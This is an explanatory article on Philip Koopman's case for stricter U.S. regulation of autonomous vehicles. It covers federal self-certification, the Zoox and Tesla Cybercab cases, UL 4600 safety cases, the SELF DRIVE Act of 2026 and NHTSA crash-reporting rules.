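# Philip Koopman on regulating autonomous vehicles: safety standards, crash reporting and state law

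## Self-certification, and what Koopman says it leaves out

Philip Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles and argues for stricter regulation of them in the United States. He was a Navy submarine officer and worked in industry before he became a professor. His first self-driving project was the university's NavLab, which he joined just after its car drove 2,800 miles to San Diego in 1995, with hands off the steering wheel for 98% of the distance. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told Congress that the industry had since spent perhaps $100 billion on the last 2%. He is the main author of UL 4600, a 2020 standard for what a company's safety argument for an autonomous vehicle must cover. His books include *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), on measuring and predicting the safety of autonomous vehicles. He also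 co-founded Edge Case Research, which works on the safety of autonomous systems, and was its chief technology officer.

Koopman complains that American law lets a company put a driverless car on public roads without showing anyone that it drives safely. Whether he is right depends first on what the federal rules cover.

### How a car reaches the road

U.S. states have long licensed drivers and written traffic laws, while the federal government has regulated vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which are binding rules on such things as brakes, lamps, mirrors and crash protection.

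Under self-certification, a manufacturer decides what testing and analysis it needs, declares that the car meets every applicable standard, and starts selling it without NHTSA's prior approval. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described its self-certification as a series of physical tests, computer simulations and engineering analyses. NHTSA quoted that statement in 2022 when it ordered the company to explain itself. After certification, NHTSA investigates if a vehicle appears to fall short of a standard. It can also pursue a safety defect in a car that meets every standard. The usual remedy is a recall, which for software often means an update.

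A design that cannot meet a standard needs an exemption, and there are two main kinds. One, for research and demonstration, was open only to imported vehicles until NHTSA extended it to American-built ones in April 2025, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The other, under Part 555 of the federal regulations, allows commercial use but requires a longer application and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2020 NHTSA granted Nuro a Part 555 exemption for a driverless delivery vehicle, which had no seats and so no occupants to protect.

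SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into levels. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but a human must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the car does the whole driving task under set conditions, and the human may look away but must take over when asked. At Level 4 the car needs no human within its set conditions, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. Regulators call the technology from Level 3 up an automated driving system. Koopman prefers "computer driver", by which he means any computer with sustained control of the steering, including at Level 2. He told Congress that Level 2 was already killing people, and he thinks it will matter more than robotaxis for years.

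### The driver that nobody certifies

"Crucially, FMVSS does not cover computer driver safety," Koopman told the subcommittee. The old division of labour between federal and state regulators assumed a human driver whom a state had tested and licensed. Once the driver is a piece of equipment, regulating it ought to be a federal job, but no federal standard covers how it drives. A company can therefore certify the brakes and airbags without certifying that the car will stop for a fire hose lying across the street.

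Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has not needed the exemptions that Zoox did because its current cars have steering wheels and pedals, as Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* explains. Nobody touches those controls when the car runs without a driver, so they determine its legal status but don't affect how it behaves in traffic.

NHTSA has since said much the same. In its July 2026 decision on Zoox, the agency wrote that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the human driver, as quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). It added that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety performance when deciding on an exemption. It can ask whether a car without a brake pedal stops in as short a distance as a car with one, but it has no standard for whether the software brakes at the right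 moment. The factual core of Koopman's objection is therefore no longer in much dispute. How much the gap matters is still an open question, since NHTSA can order problems fixed later.

Koopman argues that acting later is too late because recalls often come "after significant harm has been done". Zoox's record partly supports him. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after two Zoox vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them and were hurt. It closed the case eleven months later, after Zoox had recalled the software. Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters that Zoox recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after a crash in Las Vegas revealed that their software could mispredict the movement of a car that approached slowly from the side and stopped. But not every recall follows an injury. Zoox issued another in July 2026 after one of its robotaxis struggled in heavy smoke, and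 Transport Topics mentions no injuries.

Zoox told NHTSA in its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) that it can fix any safety problem swiftly and completely because it owns and runs its whole fleet. That is probably true for a small fleet in a few cities. Koopman worries about volume, because every update can change the computer driver. NHTSA was already struggling with the number of software recalls in 2023, and he predicted that computer drivers with frequent over-the-air updates would "completely overwhelm" its ability to manage safety this way. He acknowledged that the agency had begun to hire software specialists, but thought it planned to hire them far too slowly. Zoox's fleet of 105 vehicles is too small to test his forecast.

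He also thinks competition discourages safety. With almost no rules on the computer driver, he told Congress, a company is strongly tempted to skimp on safety and "bet on getting lucky" to reach its next milestone and raise more money from investors. Rules would protect a careful company from a careless rival. He compared the industry to the railways, where, as he understands the history, weak regulation led to deadly accidents and then to a public backlash that held back innovation for decades. His evidence was mostly a run of incidents in which robotaxis drove over fire hoses, blocked emergency vehicles or hit a bus. These show that the technology is immature, but not that any particular company sacrificed safety to meet its schedule. Still, the pressure he describes is real enough, and an executive who fears running out of money next year may discount a backlash that comes in five years.

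Koopman still did not ask for government approval before sale. That is a little surprising, because in the same testimony he praised a European rule that let Mercedes-Benz get a Level 3 system certified before it went on the road, and argued that this certainty had helped the company launch there first. For the United States, he asked that NHTSA hire faster and that manufacturers self-certify to their own industry's safety standards, including UL 4600, so that the certification would cover how the car drives.

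### The Cruise Origin: what replaces the human?

Koopman had already applied this reasoning to exemptions. In 2022 General Motors asked NHTSA to exempt the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals that it was developing for its subsidiary Cruise. Koopman filed comments in the agency's docket and posted them on his blog as *FMVSS Exemption Considerations for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2022). He argued that a petitioner may not disregard a rule merely because the car has no human driver. The rule gave the human a role in keeping people safe, and the petitioner should explain what now fills that role.

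GM argued, for example, that the Origin's sensors made the purpose of the windshield wiper rule obsolete. Koopman called the argument "ridiculous from a technical point of view". He wrote that on a car driven by a computer, the purpose is to keep every lens clear. A squashed bug can cover much of a camera's view, and the camera can't move to see around it as a human driver can.

Koopman read the rule on rear visibility the same way. GM said the rule was based on human perception, so a computer did not need it. Koopman answered that the rule exists to keep drivers from running over small children. GM's pictures showed that its cameras could see the required areas, but it gave no data showing that the software would recognise a child there, especially at night. Koopman also pointed out that sun visors reduce glare, which affects cameras too. Since a dashboard warning light prompts a driver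 to act, he thought GM should show that the computer reacts to the same fault. People also still need some information when a car has no driver. For example, a firefighter at a crash has to know whether the car is in park.

For every rule waived, Koopman wanted an explanation of how the car would still meet the underlying safety goal and a way for NHTSA to check that for itself. He conceded that GM's technical material was better than its summary. He was more critical of the claim that robotaxis deserved leniency because they would save lives one day. "NHTSA should be in the safety business, not the hopium business," he wrote. Robotaxis had driven relatively few miles at the time. Even a year later, by his count, each company had driven only one to three million miles, while human drivers average about 100 million miles between fatal crashes.

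His test is a good one, and its logic is simple, but NHTSA now says it cannot demand that kind of proof. Showing that the software recognises a child behind the car is a matter of driving performance, and in the Zoox decision the agency said it may not require higher driving performance from an applicant. GM shelved the Origin in 2024 without an exemption, so NHTSA never ruled on his comments in that case.

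### Zoox: an example that failed

A year after the GM petition, companies were asking Congress for many more exemptions. Koopman thought exemptions were reasonable for prototypes, provided that they required comparable safety and did not become a loophole for mass deployment. But he doubted the need for a large increase. In answers attached to his testimony, he wrote that at least one company, Zoox, was making the current system work. Zoox had certified a robotaxi that had no driving controls, without using an exemption, and NHTSA was "working through the paperwork".

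Four months before the hearing, NHTSA (2023) had opened an audit of Zoox's certification. It wanted to know how far Zoox had relied on tests it had devised itself, or on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to such an unusual vehicle. Inspectors later examined two of the vehicles, and in December 2024 they reported "multiple apparent noncompliances", as NHTSA (2025) recorded when it closed the case. Zoox maintained that it had certified in good faith on a reasonable reading of the rules, but it applied for an exemption. In August 2025 NHTSA granted one for demonstration rides, on condition that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicle complied with all the standards.

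The commercial exemption followed at the end of July 2026 and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, it was the first under Part 555 for a passenger vehicle with no manual controls. NHTSA (2026) waived parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, rear visibility and brakes, and found the vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant car. Three of the eight are in the 200 series on crash protection, which Koopman had described in 2023 as already updated for driverless vehicles.

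His example failed because Zoox had not made the existing rules work and ended up needing two exemptions. A narrower version of his claim still holds, because he was addressing whether the industry needed a massive increase in the cap, and a company with 105 vehicles is nowhere near the present one.

The outcome is also awkward for Koopman because the exemption came with conditions. Zoox must report data, and NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the driving system matures. NHTSA would not have had this control over Zoox if the self-certification had stood. For someone who wants oversight of the computer driver, an exemption with conditions is a better result than the one he presented to Congress.

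Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, also objected to the decision, telling Axios that there was no evidence yet that autonomous vehicles were safe. The free-market R Street Institute had supported Zoox's petition. The libertarian magazine Reason welcomed the removal of rules that make no sense without a human driver, but worried that oversight designed to evolve with Zoox's technology would favour Zoox over its rivals.

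### The Cybercab

Tesla then tried self-certification, which Zoox had given up. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a two-seater that has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and told NHTSA that the car met every applicable standard. NHTSA (2026) opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. Self-certification appeals to Tesla because an exemption would cap production, and chief executive Elon Musk's plans depend on building millions of Cybercabs, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, called Tesla's decision to ignore the exemption process "gobsmacking", in remarks that Techdirt's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026) quotes from Ars Technica.

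A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which it had to answer under oath. One concerns the brake standard, which requires a foot control that the Cybercab does not appear to have. Others cover mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of October 30, but Rivers found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026) that its public filing is one sentence declaring the whole response confidential.

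Whatever the audit finds, the case supports Koopman's main point. The audit's questions are about pedals and mirrors, and Tesla could answer all of them perfectly without telling the agency anything about how the car drives. A complaint about the driving came separately, from a petitioner who sent NHTSA three links to videos in late September and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis, including Cybercabs, were speeding in active school zones. NHTSA (2026) opened a file on October 9 to decide whether to investigate. The file listed no crashes or injuries, so this time the after-the-fact system may yet act before anyone is hurt, though it depended on somebody filming the cars.

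NHTSA is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver, so Tesla may not have to win the argument about pedals. Once the agency finishes, individual exemptions may no longer be necessary, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Makers of purpose-built robotaxis would then no longer face the conditions that come with exemptions. The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving, and it told Reason that companies would self-certify to its new standards. Koopman asked Congress for something similar in form in 2023, but he wanted to start with standards the industry had already published, whereas NHTSA has yet to write its performance standards.

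## The proposal to make companies follow their industry's safety standards

The standards Koopman wanted to start with come from engineering bodies, and companies are free to ignore them. His own, UL 4600, is the broadest because it covers the whole question of whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive unsupervised. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit American standards organisation, published it in April 2020.

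### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 standardises the safety case without prescribing the car's design. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The law firm BLG (2020) divides it into goals, argumentation and evidence. The company first defines what "safe" means for its vehicle in the places where it will run. It then breaks the claim that the vehicle is safe into narrower claims, until each rests on something an engineer can check.

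Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi will not drive over a fire hose at night. At 25 miles per hour, if the software takes half a second to react and the car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 21 metres to stop. So the company has to show that the car recognises a hose from further away than that. It has to test with flat and full hoses, on dry asphalt and on wet asphalt that reflects a fire engine's lights, and support the stopping distance with brake tests. It also needs an argument about the hoses its software will miss, perhaps that the car keeps out of any street where firefighters are working, and evidence for that argument. After launch it should count how often its cars meet a hose and fail to stop. Ten failures in a month would mean that the argument was wrong, even if the test results were good.

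The standard contains what UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) calls "extensive prompt lists" of matters to consider, because a company might never have thought of some of them, such as fire hoses. A company may skip topics that do not apply to its vehicle. Koopman told Congress that an aviation expert had helped him incorporate lessons from airline crashes into the original draft.

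An independent assessor then audits the safety case. Koopman explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and that its parts connect, while experts within the development team judge the technical substance. The assessor may be a company employee, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The company receives no certificate and need not announce that it conforms, so once the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room," Koopman told the magazine.

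UL 4600 gives criteria for judging a safety case, but it does not prescribe what the case must look like or set a road test that a car must pass. A company chooses its own definition of safe and has to defend it. This makes the standard usable for very different vehicles, but it also causes most of the trouble with turning the standard into law.

### From "encourage" to "require"

In December 2020 NHTSA (2020) asked for comments on a framework for the safety of automated driving systems. The framework would focus on how a system senses its surroundings, identifies what is there, plans a response and carries it out. NHTSA distinguished engineering measures, such as a test with a threshold, from process measures, such as a disciplined hazard analysis, and discussed UL 4600 as a process measure. The possible outcomes ranged from guidance through mandatory disclosure to new FMVSS. NHTSA did not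 choose among them and warned that a binding standard for driving competence might be premature. If regulators measured the wrong thing, they could hold back better designs and give the public false confidence.

In his 2021 paper *Proposal for putting the "Safety" back in the "S" of NHTSA*, Koopman suggested that the agency "encourage" companies to conform to the industry's standards. Only disclosure would be compulsory. Unless it was testing under a qualified safety driver, every company with highly automated vehicles on public roads would have to state which standards it met, or that it met none. A company could state "We conform to ISO 26262", but it would not be enough to claim that its approaches were "inspired by" a standard.

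Koopman left safety cases for the longer term. NHTSA would ask each manufacturer how it defined "safe", how it concluded that its vehicle met that definition, and what evidence it had. The agency should make sure that companies had "a coherent story to tell about safety" without dictating what that story was. He also wanted companies to collect data from the road and prove that they acted on warning signs before anyone got hurt.

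In April 2023, in SAE Update (2023), he was still suggesting that the industry might publicly pledge to follow its own standards. By July he wanted the government to insist. He told the House subcommittee that any automated vehicle on American roads should have to meet an acceptable level of safety, with manufacturers certifying their own conformance to five standards:

- **ISO 26262** deals with functional safety, meaning harm that results when hardware or software malfunctions.
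- **ISO 21448** deals with harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as one that fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume.
- **UL 4600** covers the safety case for the whole vehicle.
- **ISO/SAE 21434** covers cybersecurity.
- **SAE J3018** covers safety during road testing.

The proposal is stricter than a rule requiring UL 4600 alone, which serves as an umbrella for the other standards but doesn't oblige a company to use any particular one. In Koopman's view, conformance would create only a presumption that a car is safe. Before removing the safety driver, he thought, a company should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, and its car should not drive in a way that would be negligent in a human.

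Koopman wanted to compel companies to follow their own industry's safety standards because they did not claim to do so, and some actively rejected the standards. He told Congress that the Department of Transportation had already proposed a framework based on requiring conformance. That overstates what NHTSA did in 2020, which was to ask questions and describe UL 4600 as one of several tools. He said NHTSA needed both a mandate from Congress and more software staff. But NHTSA had warned in 2020 that it might not yet know what to measure, and it would not have learned that from a mandate alone.

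### Why a safety case makes an awkward federal standard

Federal vehicle standards must "be stated in objective terms", and Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that courts enforce this strictly. NHTSA says its standards also have precise and repeatable test procedures. Two laboratories that measure the same car's stopping distance should get nearly the same number, so a manufacturer can know before the first sale whether it complies. But competent engineers who read the same safety case may disagree about whether it includes enough tests on wet roads. With self-certification, that disagreement would come to light only after the cars were on the road.

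In May 2025 Koopman took up the problem in his Substack newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, with a post called "Adapting ANSI/UL 4600 Into A Self-Driving Regulatory Standard". He aimed to make the standard "objective and repeatable for regulatory use". Parts of it suit that aim. An inspector can check that a company has dealt with every prompt, that each claim points to evidence, that the evidence exists and that an independent assessor has signed. A second inspector would probably reach the same result, but the two might disagree about whether the evidence is convincing. A regulator could leave that judgement to the assessor or replace it with numerical thresholds. Leaving it to the assessor would still catch a company with no safety case, or one with large holes in it, which no current federal standard does.

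Such a rule needs other protections, since a company can write a complete but foolish safety case. A crash report or a lawsuit may still expose the bad design. Two months later Koopman published "A Holistic Approach to AV Regulation", which he described as an approach to "layered safety guardrails". The idea goes back to his 2023 testimony, where he called for combining regulators who act in advance, independent assessment, access to the courts, crash data and state enforcement of traffic law.

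### Objections

In 2020, NHTSA raised the concern that the standards are too new to write into law. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* warned readers not to expect new safety rules in the traditional form. Koopman replies that UL 4600 requires no particular technology, so it would do little to lock in current designs. Its publisher also revises it often, with a second edition in March 2022, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, and a third in 2023.

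Frequent revision helps engineers more than regulators, because a federal rule normally adopts one dated edition and NHTSA would need a new rulemaking to adopt the next. The standards still need work. Koopman and Widen (2024) proposed new definitions for ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 because robotaxis had caused kinds of trouble that the old definitions handled poorly. For example, a robotaxi can block a fire engine without hitting anything or moving dangerously. Engineers also have the newer ISO 5083, which *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats as complementary to UL 4600. A mandate can still be useful, but the need for revision favours a rule that fixes what a safety case must contain and lets the details change.

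Others doubt that a safety case proves much. Reason (2026), writing about the bill now before Congress, argued that the requirement "sounds more rigorous than it is" when a law relies on words like "sufficient" and "appropriately". UL 4600 is open to a similar complaint, since the company sets its own goal and may employ its own assessor. Koopman's best answer is that relying on testing alone is worse. He argued in 2021 that testing is necessary but never sufficient for large computer-based systems, because nobody can stage every situation a car will meet. A written argument at least shows which situations the company considered, but UL 4600 does not require the company to let outsiders read it.

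The objection with the most at stake is that the proposal would delay autonomous vehicles. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Congress' belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026) described a scenario in which a national law on self-driving cars saves more than 30,000 lives a year. James Owens, a former acting head of NHTSA who is now the chief legal officer of Nuro, took a related position in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), urging regulators to use their existing powers to bring autonomous vehicles fully into the new-car fleet.

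In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman accept that robotaxis show "an apparent reduction in collisions". But they say the industry needs hundreds of millions more miles of driving to know whether robotaxis save lives, partly because a major software change can invalidate the miles driven before it. They also expect it to be decades before there are enough robotaxis to affect national death rates.

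If that is right, spending a few months on a safety case would lead to few additional deaths this year, but it could lead to many more if it delayed the whole later expansion by the same few months. The harm from a mandate depends mainly on how much extra work it would create. A company that already has a good safety case would lose little time, and Koopman is presumably worried about the kind of company that would lose a year.

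Koopman also has a personal stake, because a federal mandate could raise the value of his standard, the guidebook he wrote to it and Edge Case Research, the company he co-founded. He points out that Underwriters Laboratories does not sell assessments, that no company has to buy one from its commercial sister firm, and that his only formal tie to the organisation is a vote on the standard's committee. Developers, suppliers, consumer advocates and government officials also had votes. These points address the suspicion that the standard is a way to make companies pay for assessments, but they do less to address an author's ordinary tendency to think that his own standard solves the problem.

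### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which includes part of the proposal. He had released a draft in January with Debbie Dingell, a Democrat. Two earlier versions, from 2017 and 2021, never became law.

Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system without a safety case supporting the conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". Among other things, the company would describe its sensors and backup systems, the conditions in which the car can drive, and its hazard analysis. It would also explain how the car obeys traffic law and responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to issue a federal motor vehicle safety standard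 requiring a safety case for each version of the system.

The bill would make federal law require, for the first time, that a company explain why its computer driver is safe, but it otherwise falls well short of what Koopman asked for in 2023. It names none of his five standards, requires no independent assessor, and lets the manufacturer choose the criteria for judging its own system. It covers only Level 3 and above, whereas Koopman wanted Level 2 included. Sidley points out that companies would still self-certify.

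NHTSA would see a safety case only if it asked. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called this "problematic" in remarks reported by Smart Cities Dive. In 2021, Koopman had proposed a more open approach, in which every company operating on public roads would publish a technically substantive summary of its safety case.

Representative Gus Bilirakis then offered a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). It lists further elements that a safety case "may include", among them a safety management system, checks on software changes and monitoring of cars in use. Koopman had told Congress that a safety management system was important and that feedback from the road was critical. The text makes monitoring optional, so nobody would have to count the hoses in the fire hose example. This is a serious weakness, because without monitoring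 a safety case depends on the engineers having guessed right before launch.

The bill's other provisions are these:

- **Crash data.** A national repository would replace NHTSA's current crash reporting order for automated driving systems. Manufacturers would also report their mileage every quarter for at least five years.
- **Controls and exemptions.** Federal standards could no longer require manual controls in a car built only for driverless use, provided that a passenger could order it to stop safely and then get out. NHTSA could allow limited commercial service with test vehicles that do not meet every standard. The bill does not change the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year on ordinary commercial exemptions. A separate draft by the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would have raised it to 90,000.
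- **Preemption.** A state could not ban the sale or introduction of a vehicle whose manufacturer had developed the required safety case, nor demand its own crash reports. States would keep their traffic laws, vehicle registration and insurance rules, and injured people could still sue under common law.

Under the preemption clause, a state would lose the power to keep out a vehicle that has a safety case, even if neither the state nor NHTSA had read it. Brooks (2026) told the subcommittee that his group had "grave concerns" about the bill's assertion of federal authority.

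The subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on February 10 to send the bill to the full committee, according to Bill Sponsor. In mid-June the committee still had no bipartisan agreement on it, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. By then, Guthrie's vehicle safety bill had left the committee without major provisions on autonomous vehicles, but committee leaders said they would keep trying to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to a larger transport bill.

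Legislation on autonomous trucks has got further. Despite the title of that briefing, it was a House committee that approved the truck framework in May, by 62 votes to 2, as part of the BUILD America 250 Act. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard under which manufacturers use a safety case to show that an autonomous truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. That is a clearer target than the absence of "unreasonable risk", although it leaves open which human drivers to compare with. UL Standards & Engagement is already promoting UL 4600, which it now publishes, as a framework for building safety cases for autonomous trucks.

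### NHTSA's rulemaking in 2026

NHTSA's own proposals have mostly concerned equipment. Between March and June 2026, it proposed to drop or adapt the rules on gear displays, windshield wipers, defrosters, tyre labels and brake pedals for cars without manual controls (Covington, 2026). NHTSA called the software's use of the brakes "an independent question" and did not address it.

On June 26 NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme that the Biden administration had proposed. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates thought a voluntary programme was too weak. Koopman had little reason to regret the withdrawal, because three years earlier he had moved from encouraging companies to follow safety standards to arguing that they should be required to. But NHTSA has not replaced AV STEP with anything mandatory.

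A rule on driving behaviour could still come from abroad. On June 24 a United Nations forum approved a global regulation for automated driving systems, with American support. It has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA conducts its own rulemaking, which Covington expects to be slow and uncertain. The UN draft compared the system with a "competent and careful human driver". William Wallace of Consumer Reports told NHTSA that such a comparison needs objective and measurable criteria, according to Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight*. UL 4600 faces the same legal difficulty. NHTSA, under Jonathan Morrison, hasn't relaxed its view of the law. Its *2026 SAE Conference Keynote* again described the agency's standards as objective and practicable, with performance targets that do not lock in a technology.

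In July NHTSA did address how the cars drive, in a letter to developers about vehicles that enter emergency scenes or block ambulances. According to Holland & Knight (2026), NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. It set no performance standard, but it asked companies to bring their solutions to a meeting and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that failed to act. Koopman would require more. He and Yoshida write that any other industry would have to undergo independent assessment and follow consensus standards before it exposed the public to such a new and life-critical technology.

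## Crash reporting under NHTSA's Standing General Order

No federal standard covers how a computer drives, so NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports to find out when one drives badly. In June 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 features. Koopman credited the agency for including Level 2. In his 2023 testimony he asked Congress to make the order permanent and widen it, but NHTSA has since narrowed it.

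### What companies have to report

The order applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, currently 106 vehicle makers, equipment makers and operators of automated fleets, so private owners don't have to report crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A crash can count even if the company's own car touches nothing, such as when a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide.

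A crash must be reported only if the automation was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. So a company can't leave out a crash just because its software handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the handover and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is driving.

A company must report a serious crash within five calendar days of hearing about it. A crash is serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For vehicles with an automated driving system, a crash also counts as serious if a vehicle is towed away. Companies with these systems must also report lesser crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if their vehicle hit something or was the only one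 involved. Makers of Level 2 systems don't have to report these lesser crashes. A company can be fined up to $27,874 a day for a late or false report.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company may ask it to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The company must mark the words in the narrative that it wants withheld. This is still a large exception, since the narrative is usually the only part that explains the crash.

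### Lighter reporting since 2025

Before the third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025, companies had one day to report a death, an injury treated in hospital or a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist. They had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however small, and file a report even in months without a crash. NHTSA also removed towing as a reason to report a Level 2 crash and stopped requiring duplicate reports from several companies about the same crash.

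Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff on call at weekends and made errors more likely. NHTSA agreed, because its follow-up often began days later and most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimated the remaining work at 19,208 hours a year for the whole industry, down from 31,319. That is about 175 hours per company, with a total labour cost of $2.4 million across the industry.

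The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers, wanted five business days to report crashes instead of five calendar days. It also objected to the order's definitions and to NHTSA's estimate of how much work reporting would take. The industry has a better case on minor crashes. In 43% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Koopman had asked only for "significant property damage" to be reported, so the $1,000 threshold excludes little that he wanted.

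Consumer Reports (2026) was among the commenters on the other side, who raised concerns about the order's definitions and about public data that may be incomplete or inaccurate. The main problem is that a company reports only the crashes it hears about. A robotaxi operator has sensors on every car and will hear about nearly all of its crashes, but a carmaker may not hear about a customer's crash with a Level 2 feature switched on. As a result, a company that collects little data from its cars can appear safer than one that collects a lot.

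NHTSA replied that a company must act on information from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, and that the agency checks the reports against police records and complaints. It declined to add independent verification, which would delay the reports. NHTSA's checks should catch a crash that makes the news, but probably not a crash at a traffic light if nobody connects the crash with the software.

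### What Koopman asked for

Koopman's list from 2023 goes well beyond crashes:

| Koopman's request | The order in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permanent reporting | Runs until April 2028; NHTSA plans a permanent rule |
| Deaths, injuries and significant property damage, whoever was at fault | Mostly covered; Level 2 makers do not report crashes that only damage property unless an air bag deploys |
| All moving violations | Not required |
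| Blocking a lane for over 60 seconds after a safety stop | Not required |
| Hard braking, with an analysis of whether the car braked for nothing | Only if it contributes to a crash |
| A duty to collect data on such events if the computer was active in the last 30 seconds | Same 30 seconds, but for crashes only, and companies report only what they learn |
| Hours and miles driven | Not required |
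| Much stricter limits on redaction | Companies may still ask to withhold the narrative and two other items |

NHTSA considered several of these ideas again in 2026, when it needed the White House budget office to renew its approval for collecting the data. Most of the fourteen comments it received supported the order but asked for changes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA kept the order as it was. It called the order "an early-warning mechanism" for defects and said it was not meant for comparing companies. It also said that reports of near-misses would add work and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

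That is a reasonable answer if the only aim is to find defects, since a single well-described crash can reveal one. But Koopman's request for reports of hard braking has merit even for that purpose. NHTSA investigated Zoox only after motorcyclists had run into two braking robotaxis, and such reports might have shown the pattern sooner. Reports of traffic violations could help in the same way, because a car that repeatedly runs red lights without hitting anyone has avoided crashes by luck.

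NHTSA says it will reconsider the 30-second window when it writes the permanent rule, and the public may be able to argue about the order's scope then. The SELF DRIVE Act's national repository would include mileage.

### Why mileage matters

California's regulator already collects mileage. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo had 201 collisions there over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. A rival with 20 collisions in one million miles would have about a tenth as many collisions but more than three times the rate. The federal reports would show only the two collision counts, without the mileage needed to calculate the rates.

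Deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive a very long way to show that its death rate is below the American average. In 2022 that average was 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 74 million. If a fleet has exactly this rate and deaths occur independently, its chance of driving *n* million miles without a death is e^(−*n*/74). This chance falls to 5% when *n* is about three times 74 (the "rule of three" in statistics), so a fleet with no deaths needs about 222 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

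A single death raises the requirement to about 351 million miles, and two raise it to 466 million. Even a fleet that really was twice as safe as the national average would have only a 22% chance of completing 222 million miles without a death.

Koopman told Congress in July 2023 that the industry needed at least 100 million more miles of driving before it could claim a lower death rate. If anything, that figure was too low. Three months later, in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, Koopman (2023) compared declaring victory to getting a medal after the first mile of a marathon.

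Comparing a fleet with the national average death rate ignores differences between roads, drivers and cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. The national average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. Whether a robotaxi should have to be safer than the average driver or the average sober driver is partly a policy choice. Britain has one death per 192 million miles, so a fleet would need about 576 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as British drivers.

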